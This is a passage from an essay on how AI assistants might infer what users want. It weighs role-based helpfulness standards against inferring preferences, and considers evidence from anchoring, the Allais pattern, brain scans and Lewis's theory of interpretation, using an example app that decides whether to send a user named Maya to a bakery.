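The ambiguity returns in broader roles, because a role has to be interpreted too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that judging helpfulness involves estimating someone's goals and whether an action served them. If Maya asks a general assistant to plan her evening, a good one has to form some view of what she is trying to achieve. Given a rule such as "respect her considered choices", the assistant still has to decide whether buying a pastry every evening is a considered choice. Examples of good assistance don't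 remove the ambiguity, because several standards can fit the same examples and lead to different judgments in a new case.

Role-based standards still have the advantage that people can discuss them in public, write them down and change them, whereas an assumption about the planner may go unnoticed in code. The standards also limit harm, because an app that isn't allowed to act on its guesses about cravings can't cause much regret by guessing wrong. But they also rule out the help that a correct guess would have provided.

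### Findings that would favour each side

The best evidence that observers are only missing information would be a brain signal that predicts a person's choices across many tasks, stays the same when the wording or order of the questions changes, and changes those choices when researchers alter it. Armstrong thinks brain scans can already help connect concepts with what happens in the brain, but a signal like this would have to do much more than show what someone is thinking about.

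Anchoring offers a more specific test. Researchers could record people's brain activity while they look at a keyboard, before showing them an irrelevant number. If the recording predicted what each person would bid without the number, and the number then pushed the bid away from that value, anchoring would seem to distort an existing preference. If no earlier signal predicted the bids, and the value first appeared with the number, people would seem to be constructing the value on the spot.

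Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour treating many mistakes as the result of limited time and mental effort, and giving more weight to choices that people make after longer thought. Evidence that people's choices converge as they think for longer, whatever their starting point, would support this approach. If longer thought led the same person to different conclusions depending on which question came first, a system would have no single endpoint to aim at. The persistence of the Allais pattern suggests that some choices may not converge.

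Comparisons between brains are relevant to Lewis's later view. If the same kind of state plays the same part in nearly everyone, researchers could learn its meaning from many people and apply it to Maya. Lewis allowed that human brains might differ so much that researchers would have to interpret each person almost independently of the others. For role-based standards, the relevant finding would come from psychology. If people agree much more about what a good assistant should do in hard cases than about what a particular user really wants, then the role is the easier target. If they disagree just as much, a role-based standard only replaces the dispute about what the user wants with one about what the assistant should do.

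Even an ideal scan might not settle which signals in Maya's brain the app should count. Suppose the scanner found a steady signal against pastries and a brief, stronger one in favour when she smells the bakery. That would confirm the craving, but an app that counted both signals would still send her to the bakery, while one that counted only the steady signal would send her straight home.
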